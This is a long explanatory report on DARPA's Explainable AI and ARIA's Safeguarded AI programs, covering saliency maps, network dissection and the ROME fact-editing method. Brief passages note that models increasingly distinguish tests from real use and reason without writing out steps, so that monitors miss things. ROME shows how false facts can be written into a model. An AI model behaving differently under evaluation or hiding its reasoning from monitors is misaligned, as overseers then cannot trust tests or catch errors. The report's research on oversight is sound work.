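# Government research programs for safer AI designs: what they produced and what could give them more influence

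## What would it take for a government research program to change how AI is built?

Government research programs for safer AI designs try to produce AI systems that people can explain, verify or trust more easily than the large neural networks now in general use. The best-known are Explainable AI and Safeguarded AI. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, ran Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which was inspired by DARPA, has run Safeguarded AI since 2024. Each is a mission-oriented research program, which means it directs public funding toward a stated technical goal, with a deadline and a manager who picks, steers and stops the projects.

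Government research programs spend little compared with the AI industry. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Kathleen Fisher, the first manager of DARPA's HACMS program, recalls in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) that the program, which produced hard-to-hack software for a helicopter, cost $80 million over four and a half years. A program of that size cannot outspend the companies, so to change how they build AI, it has to produce something they would not have made themselves but will choose to use.

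### How developers train a leading model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network: a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random. Engineers feed in a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The engineers' software then computes a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Calculus yields, for each weight, the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss, and the software adjusts all the weights at once:

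new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient of the loss)

On the next pass the right word may get a probability of 0.26, and the loss drops to 1.35. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. They then refine the model for particular tasks and teach it to work through intermediate steps before answering, a stage called post-training. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of recent improvement comes from post-training.

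Engineers call such training end-to-end because one procedure adjusts everything between input and output. The resulting systems are opaque because nobody designs intermediate steps that a person could later inspect. In an ordinary video game, a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nothing comparable is true of a language model summarising a financial document. His colleague Chris Olah says these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the network's layout, its data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside emerge from those choices.

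A developer can inspect every weight in its own model, but if the model gives a wrong drug dose, no single weight contains the mistake or the rule the model should have followed. Developers can test the model instead, though a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Testing has also become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues note.

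### Replace the design, or study it?

Early AI systems reasoned by explicit logical rules and could print a trace of their steps. But they broke down on messy real-world problems, and even the traces made poor explanations, according to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). Gunning and Aha saw an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. Deep neural networks performed best but were the least explainable, while decision trees, which are branching lists of yes-or-no questions, were the most explainable but performed worst. They called their chart of this trade-off "notional." If the tension really is inherent, readable designs will always lose to opaque ones wherever performance decides, but if it only reflects where the effort has gone, a patient funder might close the gap.

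People who want different designs usually start from assurance, meaning evidence that justifies confidence in a stated claim about how a system will behave. If people can read a system's structure or prove things about it mathematically, they have a kind of evidence that testing cannot provide. There is already demand for such systems in some markets. Amodei points out that where the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, they cannot use a model that nobody can explain.

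Amodei nonetheless argues for studying the dominant design. He thinks people can steer the technology's progress but not stop it, and research on the dominant design is useful even if nobody abandons that design. A safer alternative helps only if somebody deploys it in place of the opaque model. Amodei sells opaque models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but that does not make his argument wrong.

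The field Amodei has in mind is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained network compute. By his account, Anthropic had found over 30 million "features", roughly concepts, in one mid-sized model, and even a small model might contain a billion or more. He was willing to "bet strongly" on a reliable diagnostic within five to ten years. That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving safety problems directly. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's team made a similar turn a year later, toward work likely to help within 6 to 18 months. Neither team gave up on looking inside models, but fewer people at the leading companies are now working toward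 a model that researchers can read completely. That gives advocates of other designs a stronger case than Amodei's forecast allowed them.

### Three families of public bets

Governments have backed three broad answers to opacity.

One approach is to get explanations out of neural networks. A team can modify the network so that it learns more readable features or gives a reason with each answer. Or it can leave the network unchanged and explain it from outside, which is called post hoc explanation. For example, if a model has refused a loan, a researcher can change the applicant's income, debts and address a little at a time, record how the answer changes, and fit a short rule that reproduces the pattern. Gunning and Aha call this model induction. The rule is always an approximation, because it is fitted to the network's answers in the cases tried, and the network may have reached those answers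 quite differently.

A second family builds the system from readable or logical parts from the outset. The simplest product is an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules. More ambitious projects aim for neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logic. In February 2026 DARPA invited proposals for a program of this kind. Part of its aim is to make better use of automated reasoning, which is software that derives conclusions from explicit rules and can show each step as a proof. DARPA's *CLARA* says that industry's usual approach is to "tack" this software onto a language model, and that this gives only weak assurance. DARPA wants the two integrated from the start. In the loan example, a network might read the applicant's documents while rules that a court could examine produce the decision. The weak point is where the network passes information to the rules.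 If the network misreads a payslip, the rules will produce a wrong answer even though their logic is sound.

The remaining family leaves the opaque system as it is and relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets a written requirement (the specification) under stated assumptions about its environment (the world model). ARIA's Safeguarded AI takes this approach. In *Safeguarded AI*, its programme director, Nora Ammann, emphasises certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. Her standard example is the Lyapunov function. Suppose a controller halves a motor's speed error x every second, and take V(x) = x². V is positive unless the error is zero, and every second it falls to a quarter of its value. Those two facts prove that the error shrinks towards zero from any starting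 point, and checking them takes a line of algebra however V was found. Nobody could write V by hand for a neural network that steers a power grid, but an AI system can search for it and a small trusted program can check the result, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. People still have to trust the specification and the assumptions, and Ammann expects human auditing to concentrate there.

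These approaches would require very different changes from a company. The paradigm is the set of designs and training methods that most leading developers use by default. Readable and logical designs succeed at full scale only if the paradigm changes. Post hoc explanations and proofs can work as safeguards, which the developer adds to catch the errors of a model trained as before.

### The ARPA model

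DARPA and ARIA both use what innovation policy researchers call the ARPA model, after DARPA's original name. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) identify the model's core features as a flexible organisation and managers with unusual power to design programs, choose projects and steer them.

The process starts when the agency hires a scientist or engineer from a university, a company or elsewhere in government as a program manager. The job has a fixed term, typically three to five years and at DARPA never more than six. In the mid-2010s DARPA had about 100 program managers and roughly 250 programs, which lasted three to five years on average.

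The new manager's first task is to develop a thesis about what to build and why it might now be possible. Many at DARPA work through eight questions that George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the 1970s, drew up. These include what the manager is trying to do, in words free of jargon, how people do it today, who cares, and what the mid-term and final "exams" are. According to Fisher, the manager then has thirty minutes to present the case to the agency's leaders and thirty more to answer their questions. Fisher has led ARIA, the British version of DARPA, since early 2026, and the process there is similar. Directors first define an "opportunity space", an important and under-explored area, and then build programmes inside it, according to ARIA's *How we work*.

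Once a program is approved, the agency issues a public call for proposals, which often divides the work into parallel packages called technical areas. A former manager recalls in *The DARPA Model* that a call would draw five to ten times as many proposals as the agency could fund. The manager does not have to follow outside reviewers when choosing among them. At ARPA-E, the US energy department's copy of DARPA, about half the projects funded between 2009 and 2015 would not have been chosen on review scores alone. Azoulay and colleagues defend the practice, arguing that reviewers tend to mark down novelty, but admit that a proper empirical evaluation of the model "remains elusive".

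Contracts then run in phases, with tests along the way. The Explainable AI program had an 18-month phase and a 30-month phase, with the Naval Research Laboratory as independent evaluator. At both DARPA and ARIA, teams report every quarter, and the manager uses the reports to move money, bring teams together and drop approaches that no longer look promising. Managers stop projects less often than the model's reputation suggests. At ARPA-E, they extended budgets and schedules more often than they cut them, although projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early.

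The last step is transition, the handover of results to someone who will use and maintain them. Azoulay and colleagues call this a major challenge, especially where no public customer exists. For DARPA, the customer has often been a branch of the armed forces. For research on leading AI models, it would have to be one of a few private companies, and none has agreed in advance to adopt the results. Timing also matters because when a program ends, DARPA moves its resources elsewhere, and the people who ran the work may no longer be around to answer questions.

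Azoulay and colleagues think the model works for young technologies with much room to improve but fits poorly with extending an existing paradigm, so an agency using it will tend to favor new designs over repairs to the dominant one. The model also needs a measurable target. An ARPA-E battery program, for example, asked for a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, and anyone could see whether a team had reached it. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the model would suit a goal such as understanding the human brain, because nobody can measure progress toward it. The goal of "explainable" AI raises a similar difficulty.

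### The influence ladder

The effects that such a program can have on AI fall into four levels. A government might, for example, pay a university team to build a software detector that reads a language model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model is about to state a drug dose without good grounds.

1. *Papers and tools.* The team publishes its method and releases the code.
2. *Use by other researchers.* A hospital research group with no money from the program runs the detector on its own models and improves it.
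3. *Use by leading developers around their models.* A company with one of the most widely used models runs the detector on live conversations and blocks the answers it flags. The model is the one the company would have trained anyway.
4. *Change in how leading models are designed.* The company, and before long its rivals, train new models in which every statement about a dose has to pass through built-in rules that a pharmacist can read.

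The line between adding safeguards and changing the paradigm falls between rungs 3 and 4, and some cases are close to it. For example, a developer who uses the detector's alarms to pick better training data would still be on rung 3 if they continued to train an opaque network end to end.

Much practical safety work happens at rung 3. Developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A funder whose aim is safety should therefore value results at rung 3 as well as rung 4, and should judge them by whether they made serious harm less likely than it would have been without the program. By that measure, the dose detector succeeds at rung 3 if it catches errors that the company's own checks would have missed, while a readable model that nobody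 deploys fails even if it led to many papers.

Safeguards do become less effective over time, though. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning out. A monitor that works on one generation of models may miss things in the next. Someone has to keep rebuilding it, and a four-year program is badly placed to do that.

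Some safety gains don't require changing how AI is built. Ammann hopes for impact through three routes: verified systems that real users can compare with what they have now, an open-source toolkit that others build on, and evidence that changes what engineers and standards bodies think is achievable. The first could succeed without changing any AI model, since formally verified control software makes a power grid harder to attack whichever model the attacker uses.

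All of this is hard to measure while a program is still running. Formal evaluations count patents and publications, which are rung 1. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the transformation an agency wants may take decades to show, while its projects often last only three years.

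## What did DARPA's Explainable AI program set out to do, and what did it deliver?

The program began with DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, dated 10 August 2016. The program's manager, David Gunning, had a good record of getting research into use. According to Gunning and Aha, he had earlier run the DARPA project that produced Siri, and another whose software the US Army adopted for command and control in Iraq and Afghanistan.

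DARPA wanted AI systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". It had non-engineers in mind, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to pass on a video that software has flagged as suspicious, or an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission and needs to know when it is likely to fail. Briefing applicants the day after the call for proposals, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions such users ask, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?"

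The word "appropriately" mattered because even a clear explanation does harm if it persuades the analyst to accept a false alarm. DARPA therefore could not judge a technique without showing its explanations to people and observing what they did, and most of the program's difficulties came from that.

### Accuracy against explainability

DARPA designed the program around the tension between performance and explainability. Anyone can follow a decision tree that asks six questions about a loan applicant, but a tree that small cannot recognise a truck in a 150,000-pixel photograph. A tree large enough to do so would have too many branches for anyone to read.

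The program aimed to shift the whole curve on Gunning's chart outward, so that a developer could have more explainability for the same accuracy. DARPA's stated goal included "a high level of learning performance" but gave no number for it. The agency planned to fund a variety of techniques and let future developers choose among them. This was prudent research policy, but a company that cared only about accuracy would still have chosen the most opaque model on the chart.

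The call described three strategies.

With *deep explanation*, a team keeps the neural network but changes its data, layers or training so that the network learns features a person can recognise, or trains a second network to put the first one's decisions into words. Gunning's later progress report, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), gives the example of a system that identifies a downy woodpecker and adds that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown.

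With *interpretable models*, a team replaces the network with a model such as a Bayesian rule list. An algorithm picks the list from the data as a short series of if-then statements, each with a probability. DARPA backed such methods "even if their performance is less than optimal".

With *model induction*, a team fits a simple rule to a finished model's answers, as in the example of the refused loan. This method requires the least of developers because they do not have to change anything they have built.

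The call also allowed explanations that sound right but are wrong. DARPA suggested that story generation might "rationalize" a system's behaviour with plausible explanations, and that a second network could learn to produce explanations without anyone identifying the features the first one used. The woodpecker sentence is true of woodpeckers, but a user who reads it can't tell whether the network used the red spot.

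### Eleven teams, one evaluator and about $73 million

Gunning expected eight to twelve development teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year and combining specialists in machine learning with specialists in how people use computers. DARPA chose eleven teams, which worked on data analytics, autonomy or both. Data analytics systems had to classify events in images, video or text. Autonomy systems had to control a simulated vehicle, robot or game character, usually after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

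| Lead organisation | Approach | Problem area |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Networks that describe their decisions or work in readable modules | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal model of a trained network, found by adding and removing concepts | Both |
| UCLA | Graphs of parts, causes and goals on top of neural networks | Both |
| Oregon State | Ordinary programs with neural networks at the decision points | Autonomy |
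| PARC | Cognitive model standing between a drone's controller and its operator | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Readable reinforcement learning, and explanations of existing agents | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Networks that point to the evidence behind an answer | Data analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Neurons labelled with concepts such as "wheel" | Data analytics |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic models | Data analytics |
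| Texas A&M | Simple models that mimic deep networks | Data analytics |
| Rutgers | Selection of the examples that best explain a decision | Data analytics |

Most of the teams worked on neural networks. Gunning listed six of the eleven under deep explanation, and several of the others began with a trained network and tried to explain it. UT Dallas was unusual in developing a class of readable models outside deep learning. So although DARPA had named interpretable models as one of its three strategies, it funded relatively little work on replacing the dominant design. Most of the work it funded could only have added to that design or adjusted it.

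A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. In the 18-month first phase, each team would demonstrate its system on test problems of its own choosing. Over the next 30 months, the Naval Research Laboratory would compare the systems on common problems.

Explainable AI cost roughly $73.4 million from fiscal 2017 through 2020, assuming DARPA got what it requested for 2020. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists $11.1 million for 2017. The 2019 version lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. The total, which excludes any money for the program's closing months in fiscal 2021, would make it about as expensive as HACMS, the helicopter-software program. By early 2018 DARPA had also started Assured Autonomy, an outgrowth of Explainable AI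 that sought guarantees about learning systems rather than explanations.

### Finding what mattered by covering it up

A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of an image influenced a network's answer. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, described a way to make one without any access to the network's weights. They worked at Boston University, which belonged to the Berkeley team. Their method has four steps:

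1. Cover random parts of the image.
2. Give the partly covered image to the network and record the probability it assigns to the answer in question.
3. Repeat this several thousand times with different parts covered.
4. Score each point of the image by the average probability over all the runs in which that point was visible.

Suppose a photograph is split into four quarters showing a cat's face, its tail, some grass and some sky. If each run leaves two quarters visible, there are six possible runs.

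| Visible quarters | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|
| Face and tail | 0.9 |
| Face and grass | 0.8 |
| Face and sky | 0.7 |
| Tail and grass | 0.3 |
| Tail and sky | 0.2 |
| Grass and sky | 0.1 |

The face was visible in three runs, so its score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.47 for the tail, 0.40 for the grass and 0.33 for the sky, so the face would be brightest on the finished map.

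The grass scores 0.40 even though a network shown only grass and sky detects almost no sign of a cat. Its average is high because one of its three runs also included the face. Only the differences between scores are informative, so the method needs many runs on a real image. With few runs, a patch of grass could look important just because it happened to appear with the face more often than other patches did.

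Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed an automatic check. They deleted the image's pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and measured how fast the network's probability fell. A fast drop means the map found pixels the network depends on. This is better evidence than whether the map looks sensible to a person, who would expect the face to matter whether or not it did.

But the map shows only which parts of the image affected the network's output. A bright patch over the face could equally mean that the network responds to whiskers or to the texture of fur. A photograph with half its area covered is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles whole photographs.

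### Putting names to neurons

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether individual units inside an image network, often called neurons, respond to things that people have words for. They began with a large set of pictures in which people had outlined and labelled objects, parts, materials and colours. They ran the pictures through the network and recorded where in each picture a given unit responded. Then they kept the strongest 0.5 per cent of the unit's responses and compared those regions with the outlines.

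The comparison uses intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If a unit's strongest responses cover 100 dots, the outlines labelled "wheel" cover 150, and 50 dots belong to both, the total area is 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 and the ratio is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues gave each unit the label with the highest ratio and counted the unit as a detector for that concept if the ratio was above 0.04.

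That is a low bar, because a unit can pass it when 95 per cent of the two regions' combined area belongs to only one of them. The name "wheel detector" may therefore overstate how well the unit picks out wheels. A label also means only that the unit's activity and the concept tend to occur together. To find out whether the network uses the unit to recognise bicycles, a researcher has to switch the unit off and see how recognition changes.

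Raytheon BBN's team, which included Antonio Torralba, one of the method's inventors, planned to turn such labels into sentences. If the units for wheels and handlebars are active when the network answers "bicycle", the system can generate a sentence citing two wheels and handlebars. This sentence refers to something that happened inside the model, unlike one from a second network trained to sound plausible. The original idea predates DARPA's program. Bau and colleagues released their paper in April 2017, a month before the program started, and the team's earlier work on object detectors inside networks dates from 2015.

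### Testing explanations on people

Gunning and Aha describe an experiment with four conditions. Participants do the same task with

- the explainable system, with its explanations switched off;
- the explainable system, with its explanations switched on;
- the explainable system, with some parts of its explanations removed;
- a standard system of the best current kind, which offers no explanations.

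The design is good because it separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of making the system explainable. Suppose analysts make the right decision 62 per cent of the time with the standard system, 58 per cent with the explainable system when its explanations are hidden, and 66 per cent when they are shown. The explanations raise accuracy by 8 percentage points, but making the system explainable lowered it by 4, so an organisation that switched would gain only 4. A study that compared only the second and third figures would report twice that gain. The condition with partial explanations helps to show which part of an explanation improved decisions.

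The teams measured how satisfied users were with an explanation, whether they could predict what the system would do next, how well they performed the task, and whether they relied on the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. These measures can give conflicting results, and satisfaction is the weakest of them, because people can be pleased with an explanation that misleads them. Gunning also proposed measuring whether an explanation helped users find and correct a system's errors, which DARPA's evaluation plan marked "extra credit". For safety, helping users do this is perhaps the most useful thing an explanation could do.

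The program's experiments involved about 12,700 participants, according to the official retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek, 2021), published in *Applied AI Letters*. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85 per cent, completed the experiments on their own, many of them through online platforms that pay people for small tasks. Participants from these platforms are cheap and plentiful, but they are seldom intelligence analysts or drone operators, and they have little at stake when they accept a wrong answer.

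One of the more careful studies came from Oregon State. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) had 124 people watch an AI agent play a simple strategy game. They tested two kinds of explanation, a saliency map of what the agent attended to and a set of bars that split the agent's forecast into its parts. An ordinary agent might give only a total value for an attack, such as 40 points, while the bars would show 55 points for damage to the enemy and a loss of 15 for damage to itself. One group saw the maps, one the bars, one both and one neither.

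Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither, and they had to work much harder. Despite their better understanding, they were worse in some situations than every other group at predicting the agent's next move. An operator deciding whether to let a drone continue needs to make that prediction, and a better general understanding of how the drone works is a poor substitute.

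In *A Tale of Two Explanations* (2019), Edmonds, Gao and colleagues at UCLA studied a robot that had learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot combined a model of the forces on its hand with a kind of grammar that determined which action could follow which. About 150 students, divided into five groups, watched it work with different explanations or none. Live displays of the robot's internal decisions produced more trust than a written summary. But the explanations that produced the most trust did not correspond to the parts of the system that contributed most to its performance. A company that chose its explanations by asking customers what reassured them could therefore end up showing them parts that matter less to how well the system works.

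In *Can You Explain That?*, SRI researchers Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) used a guessing game in which players tried to identify a secret picture by asking questions of an AI system that could see it. Players succeeded more often when the system explained its answers, and a few correct explanations helped a lot even when most of the answers were wrong. Explanations that players rated incorrect or unhelpful could make them do worse than having no explanation.

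These results fit the retrospective's general findings. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues report that users in all eleven teams' experiments preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading an explanation could cancel the benefit. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, which is the most encouraging finding for safety because an overseer's job is to catch errors.

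Some participants were less positive about what users learned. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on the Charles River Analytics team, concluded that explanations must be "highly tailored to their scenario". They also found that many agents that seemed to perform well were too brittle to explain usefully, and that people formed wildly wrong ideas of how an AI system worked and were slow to give them up. If every setting needs its own explanation, a toolkit of general methods will save developers less work than DARPA had hoped.

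### What did not go to plan

DARPA dropped the common test problems that had been central to its original plan. Gunning had told applicants to avoid "unique, tailored problems for each research project" and hoped the best problems might grow into an open international competition. In late 2017 he was still considering candidates, including the strategy game StarCraft II, a driving simulator and sets of questions about images and films. In budget papers from 2018, DARPA said it intended to define "common test problems" during fiscal 2019. A year later it had removed the word "common" from that line, though it still expected the government to choose the problems for 2020. The teams went on testing their systems on problems that suited their own methods.

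The decision to let the eleven teams use different tasks, users and measures was understandable, since a system that explains how a drone plans its route and one that explains why a photograph shows an angry face have no obvious test in common. But it meant that nobody could say which technique was best, or whether any of them had improved on what existed in 2017. In other fields, DARPA had done well with common task evaluation, where every team takes the same test and gets a published score. This program instead produced a large collection of separate findings, with no ranking to help developers choose a method.

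The program also did not produce its planned computational model of explanation. Gunning had asked the psychology team for software that would predict how good an explanation was, and had scheduled delivery for two years into the program. In 2019, DARPA was still promising the model in its budget papers and expected its predictions to improve each year. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues acknowledge that the program was unable to build it.

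This was a significant loss because software that could score explanations would have let engineers train networks to explain themselves well. Engineers can train a network to recognise trucks because software automatically computes the network's error millions of times. Without a similar score for explanations, each improvement needs another experiment on people, which takes weeks. IHMC's team produced a descriptive account of how explanations work. According to this account, a good explanation corrects the user's understanding of the system, which leads to better performance and better-judged trust. The team also gave the other teams measures to use in their studies. This work helped researchers run better experiments, but they still had to test explanations on people.

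The third departure from the plan was a pleasant one. Training a network to explain itself sometimes made it more accurate. The mechanism is fairly simple. Engineers add a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the answer + (weight × loss on the explanation)

In the woodpecker example, the explanation gives the network extra information to learn from. A network trained only on the bird's name may come to rely on the tree trunk in the background, since woodpeckers are usually photographed on trunks. If it also has to mention the red spot on the crown, training pushes it towards a feature of the bird itself, which is still there when the woodpecker lands on a fence.

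Gunning, Vorm and colleagues say that this may not hold in every case and that researchers still have to work out when it does. Even so, it counts against the chart the program started from. If accuracy and explainability were inherently in tension, training networks to explain their answers should never have helped. By then, critics outside the program were attacking the same assumption on different grounds. The result does not show that a model simple enough to read can perform as well as an opaque one, because the networks that improved were still opaque. They had learned to produce explanations as well as answers, using thousands of example explanations that somebody had to pay for.

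### The toolkit

DARPA's original program page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, promised that the program would leave behind a library of software modules that others could refine for defence or commercial use. Kitware, a software company that had been part of the Berkeley team, took on the job of assembling it. According to *XAITK* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2021), the toolkit was meant to gather the program's code, data and papers in one public place and to help interested organisations use the most practical parts.

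The first purpose led to a website, and the second to software written in Python. The software gives many explanation methods the same interface, so an engineer can replace one with another without rewriting the surrounding code. Its saliency library includes RISE and related methods for image classifiers and object detectors.

Parts of the toolkit outlived the program by several years. XAITK was still online in May 2024, and Kitware released new versions of the saliency library that year with support from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which wanted tools for testing military AI. The Pentagon's operational test office also published a summary of the program in DOT&E's *XAI* (2022). The toolkit's survival is a respectable outcome by DARPA's usual standards, since research software is often abandoned when its grant ends, but it is a narrow one. The customer was the department that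 had paid for the research, and the part Kitware maintained deals mainly with image recognition. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about a year and a half after the program closed, and the commercial models that followed it mostly work with language.

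## Did the Explainable AI program influence later work on neural networks?

The program's toolkit had few users outside the Pentagon, but the program's influence on people and ideas can be traced through later papers. The clearest example is David Bau, who worked on network dissection as a doctoral student at MIT and now has his own lab at Northeastern University. Within five years he went from labeling the units of image networks to changing single facts inside language models, and DARPA paid for part of that work.

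### From naming units to editing facts

The labels from network dissection don't show whether a network uses the units they name. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They examined the 512 units in its last layer of image filters. One unit had come to detect aeroplanes, although the training data had no label for aeroplanes. They then switched units off by forcing their output to zero, and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from the rest.

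For ski resorts, the four units that mattered most were ones that responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left on | Accuracy on "ski resort" (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Switching off those 20 units only lowered the network's accuracy over all 365 scene types from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent, so the damage was specific to ski resorts. That is much better evidence of what the units do than a label is. The same approach worked on a network that generates pictures of churches. When the team switched off 20 "tree" units, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared and the network filled in the walls behind them.

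Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, went on to change an image generator's weights so that it followed a different rule. Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, brought the idea to language models. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and began by looking for the place where it recalls a fact:

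1. Give the model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its internal activity and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that the probability falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one piece of internal activity to its value from the clean run. If the probability recovers, that piece helps to carry the fact.

Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in the middle of the network, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately, and little came from attention, which moves information between words.

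Meng and Bau then treated one such block as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. A toy version shows how an edit works. Suppose the block multiplies its input by this grid of weights:

| | |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |

The input (1, 0) stands for the Space Needle, and the block turns it into (3, 1), which stands for Seattle. If Paris is (5, 1), an engineer can move the Space Needle to Paris by changing the 3 to a 5. The input (0, 1), for an unrelated building, still gives (1, 2). But an input that overlaps with the Space Needle's, such as (1, 1), now gives (6, 3) where it used to give (4, 3). In a real model many inputs overlap, so the team used a formula that disturbs the other stored associations as little as possible:

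new weights = old weights + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here k is the key, C records which inputs tend to be active together, and Λ is the correction needed to produce the new value. The method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

They tested it on 7,500 false statements. After an edit, the model ranked the new "fact" above the true answer almost every time, and for 96 per cent of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, it still ranked the true answer higher 75 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent before the edit. Ordinary retraining on the same statement also changed the model's answer reliably, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40 per cent.

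However, an edit can succeed even if the fact was not stored at that spot. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the tracing step is almost no help in predicting which layer is best to edit. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and it changes only one fact at a time, in one direction. For example, teaching a model that the Space Needle is in Paris does not teach it that Paris contains the Space Needle.

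Bau and his co-authors acknowledged the same DARPA Explainable AI contract in their 2020 paper on units and their 2022 paper on facts. In the 2022 paper, they also thanked Bill Ferguson, who had led Raytheon BBN's team in the program. A joint MIT and IBM laboratory and the National Science Foundation also helped to fund the 2020 paper, and another DARPA program and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy also supported the 2022 paper. DARPA can claim some of the credit for this work, but not for the original idea, because network dissection was older than the program.

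Other researchers used these methods. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to edit moral judgements in language models, but skipped the tracing step and used the default layer in a public software library. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), from Bau's own lab, extended ROME to a different kind of language model. Researchers have also taken the question behind network dissection well beyond image networks. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) sets out a single framework for testing explanations of individual neurons, combinations of neurons, and features that a second network has extracted.

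### What reached the AI companies

Companies began their own line of research at about the same time. Chris Olah's group was studying individual units in image networks at Google while Bau was dissecting them at MIT, and Bau cited Olah's work in 2020. Olah later continued the work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* traces the field's main ideas through this company research, some of which he did with Olah. The two groups' early work on units is best seen as parallel invention, since both had trained networks available and the same obvious question to ask.

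Contact became more direct once Bau moved to language models. Meng and Bau drew on Anthropic's account of how attention copies information. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cited Meng and Bau's work when it tried, with only limited success, to explain how individual neurons look up facts about athletes (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023, *Fact Finding*). Samuel Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was previously a postdoctoral researcher in Bau's lab.

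The program influenced company research, but through a few papers and one unusually productive scientist, Bau. If DARPA had never funded him, the companies would very probably still have had interpretability teams, but those teams would have had one fewer set of methods to start from.

### Saliency maps that ignored the network

The program also funded research on saliency maps, which drew criticism in the program's second year. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They took a trained image network and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains its decisions should change drastically.

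Randomising layers of the network changed some maps, including those from Grad-CAM, a widely used method. But guided backpropagation, which traces an answer back through the network and discards negative signals, produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers were randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. In another test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training set. Some methods still produced plausible maps for these networks, even though the networks did no better than chance on new images.

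An analyst who saw the outline of a truck in such a map would conclude that the network had found the truck, which is the kind of misplaced trust DARPA had wanted to prevent.

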